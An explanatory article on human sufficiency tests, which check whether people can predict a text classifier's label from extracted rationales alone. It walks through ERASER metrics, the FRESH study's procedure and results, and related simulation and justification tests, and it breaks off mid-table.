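# Human sufficiency tests: can people predict a model's label from its rationale alone?

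## What the test asks, and the terms it needs

A human sufficiency test is an experiment on explanations of automatic text classification. A classifier is a program that assigns a label to a text, such as positive or negative for a film review. The best classifiers are neural networks, whose inner workings do not show which parts of the text led to the label, so researchers have built methods to explain each classification. In the test, people see only the explanation, with the rest of the text hidden, and have to name the label. The share of labels they get right measures how much the explanation reveals about the label.

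*Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a survey of datasets that contain explanations, includes a very short review that calls its film "extraordinarily horrendous" and adds "I'm not going to waste any more words on it". Suppose a classifier labels this review negative, and an explanation method selects the words "extraordinarily horrendous". The reader sees only those two words, with gaps in place of the other fourteen, and then answers a question. In *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked crowd workers "Is the movie review Positive or Negative?" and told them to guess from "the parts of texts you see".

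Readers can answer that one without the missing fourteen words. Other extracts leave more doubt. The instructions that Shen and colleagues wrote for their workers include fragments from a favourable review of *Trees Lounge*. The fragments only describe the plot, in which the main character is a loser who finds a love interest. A reader may lean towards positive or negative, but the fragments don't include the reviewer's opinion of the film.

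### Rationales and labels

The text offered as the explanation of one classification is its rationale. An extracted rationale consists of words or passages from the input, with everything else hidden. A free-text explanation consists of sentences that a model or a person writes to explain the label. Wiegreffe and Marasović give an example from a task in which the classifier has to say how two sentences relate. In one sentence a white race dog runs on the track, in the other it runs around his yard, and the label is "contradiction". An extracted rationale might be the words "track" and "yard". The free-text explanation in the dataset is "A race track is not usually in someone's yard." It contains a piece of general knowledge that neither sentence states, which is why free text suits tasks where the input alone does not settle the matter. (Many papers call extracted rationales "highlights",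 or "evidence" in fact-checking. Some researchers prefer "highlight" because "rationale" suggests a human-like intention.)

The model label is the one the explained model gave, right or wrong, and the reference label is the one the dataset treats as correct. *Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) includes a review that describes Bollywood as "just a parasite of Hollywood". Its reference label is negative, but the paper's classifier labelled it positive, so a reader who answers "negative" matches the reference label but not the model label. The classifier agreed with the reference label on 90% of test reviews, so for about one review in ten, whether the reader's answer counts as correct depends on which label is used.

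The target of a test can be either the model label or the reference label. A test against the model label measures whether the rationale conveys what the model concluded, while a test against the reference label measures whether people can do the classification task from the rationale. A score is therefore hard to interpret if its target isn't reported.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can make sense to people and still misdescribe the classifier. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as "how convincing the interpretation is to humans" and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines faithfulness in nearly the same way, but refers to the model's behaviour on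 a particular input, which is easier to observe than its reasoning.

Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the gap with a separate program that learns from human-written explanations to explain a classifier's decisions. Its output will tend to resemble the reasons people give, whatever the classifier did. Jacovi and Goldberg consider this possibly the worst case when a judge relies on a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, because the judge will take the explanation as an account of how the model reached its prediction. *State over Tokens* (2025) applies the same distinction to the reasoning that large language models write out, which can read like a valid derivation of the answer without reliably describing the computation behind it.

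Human sufficiency is on the plausibility side of this division because it depends on what people make of the rationale. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020), the study that the next section follows, classifies it that way. It is narrower than plausibility, though, because people name a label, which is either right or wrong, instead of rating how convincing the explanation is. A rationale can lead people to the right label without being a convincing explanation. For example, anyone can tell the label of a film review from "two stars out of ten", but the phrase gives no reason for that label, which makes it a simple case of label leakage.

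### One network selects, another classifies

Some classifiers are designed to predict a label from a rationale alone, as people do in the human test. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) describes one with two networks. The selector, called the generator in the paper, receives the whole text and gives each word a probability of being selected. Sampling from these probabilities produces a mask, which has a one or a zero for each word. The second network, called the encoder, receives only the words marked one and predicts the label from them.

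Nobody tells the selector which words are the right ones. Both networks learn together from texts with reference labels, by reducing the average of this cost:

$$\text{cost} = \lVert \mathrm{enc}(z,x) - y \rVert^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_t z_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|$$

Here $x$ is the text, $z$ the mask and $y$ the reference label in numerical form. The first term is the squared error of the prediction from the selected words alone. The second counts the selected words, and the third counts the switches between selected and unselected text. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ weight the penalties for length and fragmentation. In the film review, the mask for "extraordinarily horrendous" selects two words and has two switches. A mask for "horrendous" and "waste" also selects two words but has four switches, so its penalty is $2\lambda_2$ higher, and it can be chosen only if it reduces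 the squared error by at least that much.

In an example from Lei and colleagues, a beer has five stars for its look, and the rationale is "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) describes their design as a two-player game and uses it as a starting point.

The attraction of this design is that words outside the mask never reach the second network, so they cannot have informed its prediction. But Jain and colleagues, whose system also has separate networks for extraction and prediction, concede that it cannot readily show why the extractor picked a passage or how the predictor turns that passage into a label.

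A second gap matters more here. Lei and colleagues require that people be able to interpret a rationale and that it suffice for nearly the same prediction as the full text. They train for sufficiency, but state that they assume a short selection is interpretable. A human sufficiency test checks that assumption by replacing the second network with a person, who receives the same selected words and has to name the label.

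### Machine sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Many classifiers have no selector. They process the whole text, and a separate method afterwards gives each word an importance score and keeps the words with the highest scores as the rationale. Whether those words would have been enough for the classifier is then an open question. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people marked the passages that support each label, proposed two measures. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that model $m$ gives to class $j$ on the full text $x$, where $j$ is the class it predicted. Let $r$ be the rationale, and $x \setminus r$ the text with the rationale removed. Then

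$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

Sufficiency is the drop in the model's confidence when it is given only the rationale, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness is the drop when it is given everything except the rationale, so higher is better. The following calculation uses invented probabilities for the film review, with "extraordinarily horrendous" as the rationale.

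| Text given to the classifier | Probability of "negative" | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Whole review | 0.95 | |
| Rationale only | 0.90 | sufficiency = 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05 |
| Review without the rationale | 0.70 | comprehensiveness = 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25 |

The two words are nearly sufficient but not comprehensive, because the refusal to waste any more words on the film remains and still points to a negative label. If the rationale also included "waste any more words on it", the remainder would be "this film is and I'm not going to". The probability might then drop to 0.50, which would raise comprehensiveness to 0.45.

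Sufficiency scores are often misread because some papers report the loss of confidence, where lower is better, and others reverse it. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) subtracts the loss from one and counts any gain in confidence as zero loss. The review then scores 0.95 instead of 0.05, and higher is better. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026) also uses the reversed form.

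Carton and colleagues also found that an empty rationale can look sufficient. One of their classifiers, built to detect personal attacks in comments, predicted "no attack" when it received no text, so an empty rationale for a harmless comment scored 0.971 on their scale. They correct for this by rescaling the score so that the empty text counts as zero and no loss of confidence counts as one. If the film classifier gave "negative" a probability of 0.60 on an empty text, the empty rationale would score 0.65 in the reversed form, and rescaling would lower the two-word rationale's score from 0.95 to (0.95 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.86.

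Even after that correction, the score depends on more than the rationale, because it is the difference between two predictions and the hidden part of the text affects one of them. For example, a review might praise the acting and complain about everything else. If the classifier gives "positive" 0.60 on the whole text and 0.95 on the praise alone, the ERASER sufficiency is −0.35. The complaints affect that score as much as the praise does. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) similarly concludes from experiments that sufficiency reflects the effect of the surrounding text and by itself gives only relative information. Shanklin and colleagues also prove that sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order.

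None of these numbers measures whether a person could name the label from the rationale. Carton and colleagues give an example in which machine and human sufficiency differ sharply. One sentence has a man who sits on a couch, the other has him "laying down", and human annotators marked "sits" and "laying" as the rationale. Those two words are enough for a person to see the contradiction. The classifier had not learned that they contradict each other, and the rationale's machine sufficiency score was 0.002 out of 1. Machine and human sufficiency therefore need to be measured separately.

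### Human accuracy

The human measurement is simpler. For $N$ items, let $a_i$ be the reader's answer on item $i$ and $t_i$ the target label. Then

$$\text{human accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_i = t_i]$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[a_i = t_i]$ is one when the answer matches the target and zero otherwise, so its mean is the share of answers that match. Chen and colleagues call agreement with the model's label "human accuracy", while Jain and colleagues report human accuracy against the document's correct label.

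A made-up test with 50 film reviews illustrates the difference. Readers match the reference label on 41 reviews, a human accuracy of 0.82. The classifier mislabelled five of the 50. Readers gave the reference label on four of those five and the classifier's label on the other. Scored against the model label, the same answers therefore lose four matches and gain one, which leaves 38 matches and an accuracy of 0.76.

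Researchers can use human accuracy to compare explanation methods. When each method extracts the same amount of text from the same inputs, the one whose rationales yield higher human accuracy conveys more label information to people, though it is not necessarily more faithful to the model. The test can also show whether people can learn anything about the label from text that is sufficient for a network to predict it, which Lei and colleagues did not check.

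The test also has a practical use beyond explaining models. Jain and colleagues point out that short extracts could save time for people who classify documents for a living. One ERASER dataset contains reports on medical trials, averaging 4,761 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the task is to say whether a treatment significantly increased an outcome, significantly decreased it or had no significant effect. A few well-chosen sentences would spare the reader most of the report. For this use, it makes sense to score readers' answers against the reference label and compare their accuracy with that of people who read the whole report.

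## The basic procedure, followed through one study

Jain and colleagues tested whether people can use the rationales from FRESH, the extraction method introduced in their paper. They compared FRESH's rationales with those from Lei and colleagues' two-network design, with passages that people had marked as evidence, and with random text. The study is small and dates from 2020, but it includes every step of a human sufficiency test.

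### How FRESH extracts text

Lei and colleagues train the selector and the classifier together. This is difficult because a classifier learns little from badly chosen words, and a selector gets no useful signal from a classifier that has learned little. *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) calls this a "chicken and egg" dilemma and deals with it by having a small model learn from a larger one's rationales. Jain and colleagues report that the results of joint training vary a lot and depend on careful tuning. FRESH trains its parts one after the other instead.

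First, an ordinary classifier learns the task from whole texts. Each word then gets an importance score, for example from the gradient, which measures how strongly the classifier's output responds to a small change in that word's numerical representation. FRESH keeps the highest-scoring part of each text, a fixed share that is 30% for film reviews. An extractor network can learn to predict which words are kept. Finally, a new classifier learns the task from the extracts alone, so words outside the extract cannot inform its prediction, as in the design of Lei and colleagues. But the first classifier processed the whole text, so those words may have influenced which words were extracted.

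An extract can be contiguous (one unbroken passage) or scattered (words from different places). Suppose the text is "A dull plot, though the lead actor is superb throughout", and the extract may contain three of its ten words. Suppose also that "dull" scores 0.9, "superb" 0.8, "plot" 0.3, "though" 0.2 and every other word 0.1. The scattered extract is "dull", "plot" and "superb", which could come from a positive or a negative review. The contiguous extract is "dull plot, though", the three consecutive words with the highest total score, and a reader would probably answer "negative".

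### The test, step by step

1. Choose tasks that the readers can do. Jain and colleagues used two datasets from the ERASER benchmark. Movies contains film reviews with a positive or negative label. Each item in MultiRC has a passage, a question and a candidate answer, and the label is True if the answer is correct and False if it isn't. They left out the dataset of medical trial reports because it needs expert readers, who are slow and expensive. When DeYoung and colleagues hired medical professionals to mark the evidence in such reports, a document took 31 minutes and cost $13 on average. Fluent English speakers needed about five minutes for a film review.

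2. Draw items that the classifiers did not learn from. The study used 100 items from the test portion of each dataset. MultiRC needs some care here because its 4,848 test items come from only 83 passages, an average of 58 items per passage. A random draw of 100 items would cover only about 58 different passages, and a reader who meets the same passage twice may answer the second item from memory.

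3. Produce a rationale for every item from every source. The study had four sources: people, random selection, the method of Lei and colleagues, and FRESH. The last three each supplied a contiguous and a scattered version, which makes seven versions of each item. It is best to give any one reader only one of the seven, again because of memory.

4. Hide the rest of the text. In MultiRC the question and the candidate answer have to stay visible, since otherwise there is nothing to call true or false. Readers should not know the full text beforehand either. In a recent study of court decisions, Namazov and colleagues had annotators read the entire decision first and then judge whether the rationales alone would establish a violation. Their annotators gave an opinion about sufficiency, whereas readers in a human sufficiency test have to predict a label they don't know.

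5. Check the interface with human rationales. If readers cannot name the label from passages that other people marked as evidence, the instructions or the layout may be at fault, and a low score for a machine's rationales would then mean little.

6. Recruit and brief the readers. Jain and colleagues had three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, answer each item. Some tasks call for more preparation. For *Cross-Modal Rationale Transfer for Explainable Humanitarian Classification on Social Media* (2026), graduate students and research scholars received an introduction to crisis-related information before they judged rationales from tweets.

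7. Ask for the label, and then for any ratings. The workers also rated their confidence on a four-point scale and the readability of the text on a five-point scale. Readability needs its own question because a fluent passage of plot summary is easy to read and may still give no hint of the verdict.

8. Combine the answers to each item. Jain and colleagues took the majority vote, which always exists with three workers and two labels. Voting tends to raise the score when most workers do better than chance. If each worker is right 70% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is right 78% of the time. Scores from majority votes are therefore not directly comparable with scores from single readers.

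9. Compute human accuracy for each source, and compare it with the random-text baseline. The target in this study was the reference label.

Seven versions of 100 items, with three workers each, come to 2,100 answers per dataset and 4,200 across the two datasets. At one minute per answer, that would be 70 hours of paid work.

Timing a few items first helps in setting a fair rate of pay. DeYoung and colleagues paid Mechanical Turk workers $1.50 per document to mark evidence in encyclopedia articles, which took 21 minutes on average. That comes to about $4.30 an hour, a low rate they had not intended. Anyone who repeats the FRESH study now will need another source of workers, since Mechanical Turk closed permanently on September 30, 2026, according to Amazon's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026).

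A repeat study should also add one point to the raw confidence scores before comparing averages, because the MultiRC instructions show workers a scale from 0 to 3, but the paper reports it as 1 to 4.

### What the readers got right

The table below shows the accuracies for contiguous rationales on Movies, with human rationales and scattered random words for comparison. The last column shows the difference from contiguous random text.

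| Movies: source of the rationale | Human accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.99 | +0.15 |
| FRESH, contiguous | 0.92 | +0.08 |
| Lei and colleagues, contiguous | 0.88 | +0.04 |
| Random, contiguous | 0.84 | 0 |
| Random, scattered | 0.65 | −0.19 |

The 0.99 for human rationales shows that the interface worked and that part of a review can be enough. The 0.84 for contiguous random text is more surprising, since nobody chose that text for its content, but the passages were long. A film review in this dataset averages 774 tokens, so 30% of it is about 232 tokens, or several sentences. DeYoung and colleagues had annotators mark all the evidence in 50 of the reviews, and it made up 19% of the text. At that rate, a random passage of 232 tokens contains about 44 tokens of evidence on average.

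Scattered random words contain just as much evidence on average, yet readers got only 65 of 100 labels right from them. The difference must come largely from the layout. A word like "funny" helps little if the reader cannot tell whether "not" came before it, or whether it described the film or a character's hat.

The baseline therefore has to match the rationale in layout as well as length. Contiguous FRESH rationales score 27 points higher than scattered random words. Contiguous random text scores 19 points higher than scattered words, so only the remaining 8 points are evidence that FRESH selects informative passages. FRESH closes about half the gap between contiguous random text and human rationales, and the method of Lei and colleagues closes about a quarter.

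The results for contiguous rationales on MultiRC are much weaker.

| MultiRC: source of the rationale | Human accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| FRESH, contiguous | 0.69 | +0.04 |
| Random, contiguous | 0.65 | 0 |
| Lei and colleagues, contiguous | 0.57 | −0.08 |

People labeled four more items in 100 correctly from FRESH's rationales than from random text, a difference too small to rule out chance, as the section on scoring explains. They did worse with rationales from the method of Lei and colleagues than with random text. In the full test set, 57% of the items have the same label, so a person who always gave that label without reading any text would also score about 0.57.

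MultiRC is harder for an extraction method because MultiRC questions depend on several sentences. People marked an average of 2.3 pieces of evidence per item in the training data. A passage averages 303 tokens in 15 sentences, and FRESH keeps 20% of it, or about three sentences. If an answer depends on two sentences at random positions, a run of three consecutive sentences contains both about 3% of the time. Related sentences are often close together, so the true figure is probably higher, but a single short run will still miss evidence in many items.

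Readers reached 0.65 with random text partly because the labels are unevenly split. Readers can also judge some candidate answers from the question alone, because an answer may be implausible or may not fit what the question asks. The study had no condition in which readers received the question and the answer without any of the passage. Adding one would be easy and would show how much of the 0.65 comes from the passage.

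### How the authors' conclusion compares with the numbers

Jain and colleagues conclude that variants of FRESH outperform "end-to-end" (jointly trained) approaches in both automatic and manual evaluations. In the human study, the accuracies for contiguous rationales support this conclusion. FRESH leads the method of Lei and colleagues by four points on Movies and twelve on MultiRC.

Most of FRESH's twelve-point lead on MultiRC comes from the competing rationales doing worse than random text, while FRESH itself did only slightly better than random text. Joint training may have gone badly on this dataset, since its results vary so much. The study therefore gives some evidence that FRESH is the better of the two methods for readers, but little evidence that its rationales on MultiRC are good.

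The study also compares two systems rather than two explanations of one prediction. FRESH and the method of Lei and colleagues each have their own classifier, and the two may label the same review differently. A reader who does better with FRESH rationales has learned more about the review, but not necessarily more about either classifier.

Scoring against the reference label adds to this problem because it doesn't directly measure whether readers can recover the model's label. Its advantage is that all four sources share one target, including human and random rationales, which don't explain any classifier's prediction.

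The scores alone do not show how often readers matched the model label. Suppose the classifier had mislabelled 10 of the 100 film reviews, while readers matched the reference label on 92. Readers would match the model label on 98 reviews if all eight of their errors fell on reviews the classifier also got wrong, and on 82 if none did. Their accuracy against the reference label would be 0.92 in both cases, so measuring agreement with the model requires scoring the individual answers against the model label.

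### Decisions to make before running a test

The study's design and its gaps suggest a list of decisions to make before collecting any answers.

- What will readers do: name the label, predict the output for a changed input, or judge whether the rationale justifies a label?
- Is the target the model label or the reference label?
- How will you draw the items, and how many of the classifier's mistakes should they include?
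- How long may a rationale be, and do all sources have the same limit?
- Are the rationales contiguous or scattered, and which other text stays visible?
- Who are the readers, what do they need to know, and how many will answer each item?
- Will you score single answers or majority votes, and which baselines will you compare them with?
- If you want to draw conclusions about the model, what separate test will show that it used the rationale?
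- If the explanation is free text, does it state the label outright?

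## Choosing the question: prediction, counterfactual or justification

Jain and colleagues asked people to name a label from part of a text. Other researchers have asked people different questions about explanations, often under similar names. In one study, "justifying" a prediction means people guess a hidden label, while in another they rate a label they can see. Researchers can draw different conclusions from the scores depending largely on what people see before they answer.

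The review that calls its film "extraordinarily horrendous" can illustrate each question. Again, those two words are the rationale and "negative" is the model's label.

### Prediction with the input in view

Jain and colleagues write that their test aligns with an earlier paper, *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016), which calls a method interpretable if a user can "correctly and efficiently predict the method's results". The paper's own method summarises a large collection of images by choosing prototypes and criticisms from it. Prototypes are typical members of a group, and criticisms are members that the prototypes represent badly, such as a dog in a costume among ordinary pictures of its breed.

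Kim and colleagues ran a pilot study with four men. Each question showed six groups of related animals, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and a new photo from one of the groups. The participant had to say which group the photo belonged to. The examples that represented each group varied between conditions.

| Examples of each group | Correct answers | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 1.37 |
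| Prototypes only | 75% | 1.04 |
| Random images | 55% | 1.31 |
| All images | 56% | 1.86 |

Guessing would give about 17%. Each participant answered 21 questions, three of them for practice, so the whole table is based on 72 answers. Jitkrittum (2017) listed the small number of subjects among the open questions in slides on the paper for a machine learning journal club. The 12.5-point advantage of adding criticisms could easily be chance. The times are still a useful addition, because the most accurate condition was not the fastest. Jain and colleagues did not compare their methods on speed.

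The pilot study resembles a human sufficiency test only in that people predict a label and the researchers count the correct answers. Participants saw the whole new photo, and the examples explained the groups, not the classification of that photo. Someone who already knew what a kit fox looks like could have answered without any examples. The researchers also scored answers against the group the photo came from, which is a reference label, whereas the definition refers to the method's results.

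Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, described a task that fits the definition better, called forward simulation. People receive an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is right. For the film review, the reader would see all sixteen words, with "extraordinarily horrendous" highlighted, and say which label the classifier gave.

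Almost anyone would answer "negative" without the highlighting, which makes a raw forward simulation score hard to interpret. Suppose the classifier agrees with the reference label on 90% of reviews. A person who understands every review and ignores every explanation will match the model's label 90% of the time. The explanations can improve the score only on the other 10%, where the classifier made a mistake. Forward simulation therefore needs a second condition in which people predict the label from the input alone, and the result is the difference between the two scores. The random-text baseline serves the same purpose in a human sufficiency test.

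Forward simulation is better for testing whether explanations help people notice a classifier's mistakes. Someone who reads a full hostile review with only the compliments highlighted may realise that the classifier labelled it positive. Someone who sees only the compliments will also answer "positive", but cannot tell that the label is wrong.

Interpreting reported forward simulation scores requires looking closely at the procedure used to obtain them. Hase and Bansal (2020) found in *Evaluating Explainable AI* that researchers had implemented the task in many different forms, and they called for consensus on how to do it.

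### Predicting the answer to a changed input

Doshi-Velez and Kim also defined counterfactual simulation, in which people receive an input, the model's output and an explanation, and say what must change for the model to give a different output. They allowed for variants. In the studies below, the researchers change the input and people predict the new output. Hase and Bansal, who showed people a random changed input, wrote that to their knowledge nobody had measured counterfactual simulation for machine learning models before.

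In the film example, the reader would see the full review, the label "negative" and the rationale "extraordinarily horrendous", then predict the classifier's label for a new version that reads "This film is two hours long and I'm not going to waste any more words on it." A reader who takes the rationale for the classifier's whole reason may expect the label to change. But in the invented figures from the first section, the probability of "negative" was still 0.70 without those two words, so the label would probably stay the same. The rationale does well in a human sufficiency test and still misleads people about the changed review, because it leaves out the other words that pointed to "negative".

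*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) applied counterfactual simulation to free-text explanations by large language models. If a model answers that eagles can fly and gives the explanation that all birds can fly, people will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. The explanation is false, but it helps people predict the model's answer correctly if the model does give that answer.

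A coherent and factually correct explanation can still give people the wrong expectation about a model's other answers. When the researchers asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, it answered yes, explaining that a BLT contains bacon and that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. People reading this would expect it to say that pork belly is also hard to find there, but GPT-4 said it wasn't.

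The main measure in this study is precision:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x' \in C^*} \mathbf{1}[h(x') = o_{x'}]$$

Here $h(x')$ is the answer a person expects to the changed question $x'$, and $o_{x'}$ is the model's actual answer. The set $C^*$ contains only questions for which the explanation implies an answer. For example, people can infer whether pigs can use chopsticks from an explanation that omnivores can use them. They can't infer this from an explanation that omnivores can eat meat, so in that case the question is left out of $C^*$.

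Precision is calculated like human accuracy, except that it excludes questions for which the explanation implies no answer. Suppose there are ten changed questions, the explanation implies an answer to six of them, and the person predicts five of those six correctly. Precision is 5/6, or 0.83. If the person also had to guess the other four and got two right, human accuracy would be 7/10. Chen, Zhong and colleagues therefore report a second measure, generality, which is higher when the questions in $C^*$ differ more from one another.

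On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require several facts, precision was about 77% for the older GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4. To test whether the measure could detect bad explanations, models had to argue for the answer they had rejected, and precision fell from 83% to 38%.

They also asked people to rate how plausible the explanations were, based on factual correctness and logic. These ratings had a correlation of only 0.01 with precision, while different people's ratings had a correlation of 0.39 with each other. At least for these explanations, plausibility ratings could not replace a prediction test.

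The study had no condition without explanations, so it doesn't show how many answers people could have predicted without them. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) included such a condition. Its 28 volunteers first saw a StrategyQA question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up. In a second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer.

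The explanations raised accuracy from 0.614 to 0.634, or about 15 more correct predictions in 700. Average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. If Hong and Roth had asked only about confidence, the explanations would have looked very helpful.

The gain also depended on how the researchers had changed the questions. Explanations raised accuracy from 0.76 to 0.82 when the follow-up added relevant facts, but lowered it from 0.56 to 0.54 when GPT-3.5 had written the follow-up. Follow-ups that reversed an assumption of the original question were the hardest, and people did worse than guessing on them both without explanations (0.36) and with them (0.40). The results for people are less consistent than Hong and Roth say in their summary, which states that explanations "consistently improve" accuracy for people and for language models.

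The instructions told volunteers to guess the robot's answer rather than give their own opinion, which applies to any test against the model's label. Without this instruction, someone who thinks the model is wrong may give the answer they believe is true, and the researchers will count that as a failed prediction.

Even a clear gain could come from help with the task rather than from information about the model. A second study, Hong and Roth's *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), used a language model in place of human readers to predict other models' answers to questions about a passage. Step-by-step reasoning from Llama-3-8B, a small open model, raised the share of exact matches by 24.0 points when predicting that model's own answers. The same reasoning raised it by an average of 18.2 points when predicting the answers of two other models. So about three quarters of the gain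 could have come from help with the passage itself. Giving readers another model's explanation is a useful control for this in human studies too.

### Rating a justification

Researchers can also show people the label and ask whether the explanation justifies it. Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues did this for the arcade game Frogger in *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019). They recorded players explaining their moves aloud, then trained a network to write similar explanations for any move.

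In their first study, 128 people watched five videos of one move each. Every move came with three rationales: one from the network, a random comment from the players' collection, and a comment that three researchers had agreed was the best for that move. For each rationale, people stated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that it

- made them confident in the character's ability to perform its task,
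- looked like the work of a human,
- adequately justified the action, and
- helped them understand why the agent behaved as it did.

The network's rationales scored higher than the random comments and lower than the best human ones. People seem to have rated the rationales and comments relative to one another, because the same human comments received lower ratings when shown next to the more detailed of two kinds of network rationale. Ratings are therefore hard to compare across studies that showed people different alternatives. Human players made the moves in the videos, so the ratings measure how good the comments seemed to people and could not have shown why a game-playing program chose a move.

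Jain and colleagues write that their sufficiency test aligns with two of these criteria, confidence and adequate justification. But the two studies measured largely different kinds of confidence. Ehsan and colleagues asked about confidence in the character's ability, while Jain and colleagues asked people how confident they were in the label they had just chosen. Even this second kind of confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. On MultiRC, readers got fewer labels right from the contiguous rationales of Lei and colleagues' method than from FRESH's, but were slightly more confident on average (2.90 against 2.78).

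Adequate justification is closer to sufficiency, but people in the Frogger study had already seen the move, which corresponds to the label, so they had nothing to predict. A rationale can also meet either criterion without meeting the other. Text that leaks the label, such as "two stars out of ten", is sufficient but justifies nothing. One of the network's rationales is that the frog jumped off its log because the middle log would not come in time. Someone who has just watched the frog move down can accept that as a reason, but someone who has only the text can't tell whether the frog went down, left or right.

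A simpler test is to ask people only whether the explanation supports the label. Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) used this test in *WT5?!* to evaluate a language model they had trained to give a label followed by an explanation. For the film review, a rater would see the full text, the label "negative" and the words "extraordinarily horrendous", and would presumably answer yes. Five people rated each of 100 examples per dataset, and an explanation counted as good if most of them said yes. The researchers put a question with a known answer into every batch of ten, and had the batch rated again if someone got it wrong.

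| Dataset | Good explanations, model | Good explanations, dataset's human authors |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI (how two sentences relate) | 90% | 78% |
| CoS-E (common-sense questions) | 30% | 16% |
| Movies | 94% | 99% |
| MultiRC | 50% | 51% |

The low figures for CoS-E partly reflect the dataset. One of its human explanations for the answer "printer" consists of the words "health complications".

The MultiRC results show how much the choice of question matters. When Narang and colleagues asked raters whether the human explanations supported the label, only 51% passed. Yet in the study by Jain and colleagues, people who saw the human rationales from MultiRC named the right label for 87% of the items. The results probably differ because Narang and colleagues showed raters one extracted passage at a time, and a passage may be necessary without being enough to support the answer by itself. Their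 procedure can identify passages that don't belong in a rationale but, as they acknowledge, can't show that one is missing. A human sufficiency test can, because readers have only the rationale to work from.

A rationale can also support a label without adding anything to it, as in "the review is negative because the reviewer's opinion is negative". *REV* (2022), a paper on measuring the information in free-text explanations, therefore has raters judge first whether the explanation justifies the answer, and then how much information it adds beyond repeating it.

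Support ratings measure plausibility, not faithfulness. Narang and colleagues note that their model could simply make up an explanation that sounds reasonable.

In *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019) use the word "justify" for a different task. They distinguish three purposes of explanations, which are to reveal how a model behaves, to justify its predictions, and to help people investigate predictions that the model is uncertain about. They test each purpose separately. In the justification test, people see only the most important fragments of a text and guess its class, so it is a human sufficiency test. Guesses are scored against the model's label, so the explanation method also gains points when people guess the same wrong class as the classifier.

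This test uses only predictions that the classifier made with high confidence, so that ambiguous texts and weak models don't make the explanations unclear. The score may therefore not hold for borderline predictions, which the third test covers.

### Rationales for the opposite label

The extracted rationales discussed so far were all meant to support either the label the classifier gave or the one the dataset treats as correct. In *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) select a separate rationale for every possible label. From a favourable beer review, their system picks "two inches of frothy light brown head with excellent retention" to support a positive label for appearance, and "really light body like water" to support a negative one. The second extract is a counterfactual rationale, where "counterfactual" refers to the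 label and the review itself stays the same.

The system has a selector and a discriminator for each label. The positive selector extracts words from both positive and negative reviews, and the discriminator learns to tell which kind of review each extract came from. Training rewards the selector when the discriminator classifies an extract as coming from a positive review, even when the review is negative. Commas and filler words don't help the selector on positive reviews, because they are just as common in negative ones. The best strategy is to extract words that occur more often in positive reviews than in negative ones, and to look for the same words in negative reviews.

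For their human study, Chang and colleagues drew 100 reviews from each of eight sets, with equal numbers of positive and negative labels. Readers saw either the rationale for the reference label or the counterfactual rationale, with the other words blocked out. A rationale succeeded if the reader chose the label it was selected to support, which for a counterfactual rationale was the opposite of the reference label. In the film example, a selector could extract "extraordinarily" to support a positive label, and that rationale would succeed if the reader answered "positive".

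For the two sets of Amazon product reviews, readers had to name only the sentiment, so guessing would succeed half the time. The beer and hotel reviews discuss several aspects, such as a hotel's location, service and cleanliness. For these, readers also had to name the aspect that the visible words were about, so guessing would succeed only one time in six.

The instructions warned that the blocked words might be a trick. For instance, "This is not bad" becomes "This is ■ bad" when the selector leaves out "not". Readers who expect tricks may also distrust genuine clues, so the scores are not directly comparable with scores from a test without a warning.

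The next table contains the success rates for the beer and hotel reviews. "Both" means the reader gave the intended sentiment and the right aspect.

| Set | Reference label: sentiment | Reference label: both | Opposite label: sentiment | Opposite label: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 85% | 59% | 68% | 41% |
| Beer, aroma | 81% | 42% | 59% | 13% |
| Beer, palate | 85% | 68% | 69% | 43% |
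| Hotel, location | 83% | 74% | 53% | 41% |
| Hotel, service | 93% | 78% | 56% | 36% |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 96% | 52% | 62% | 8% |
| Guessing | 50% | 17% | 50% | 17% |

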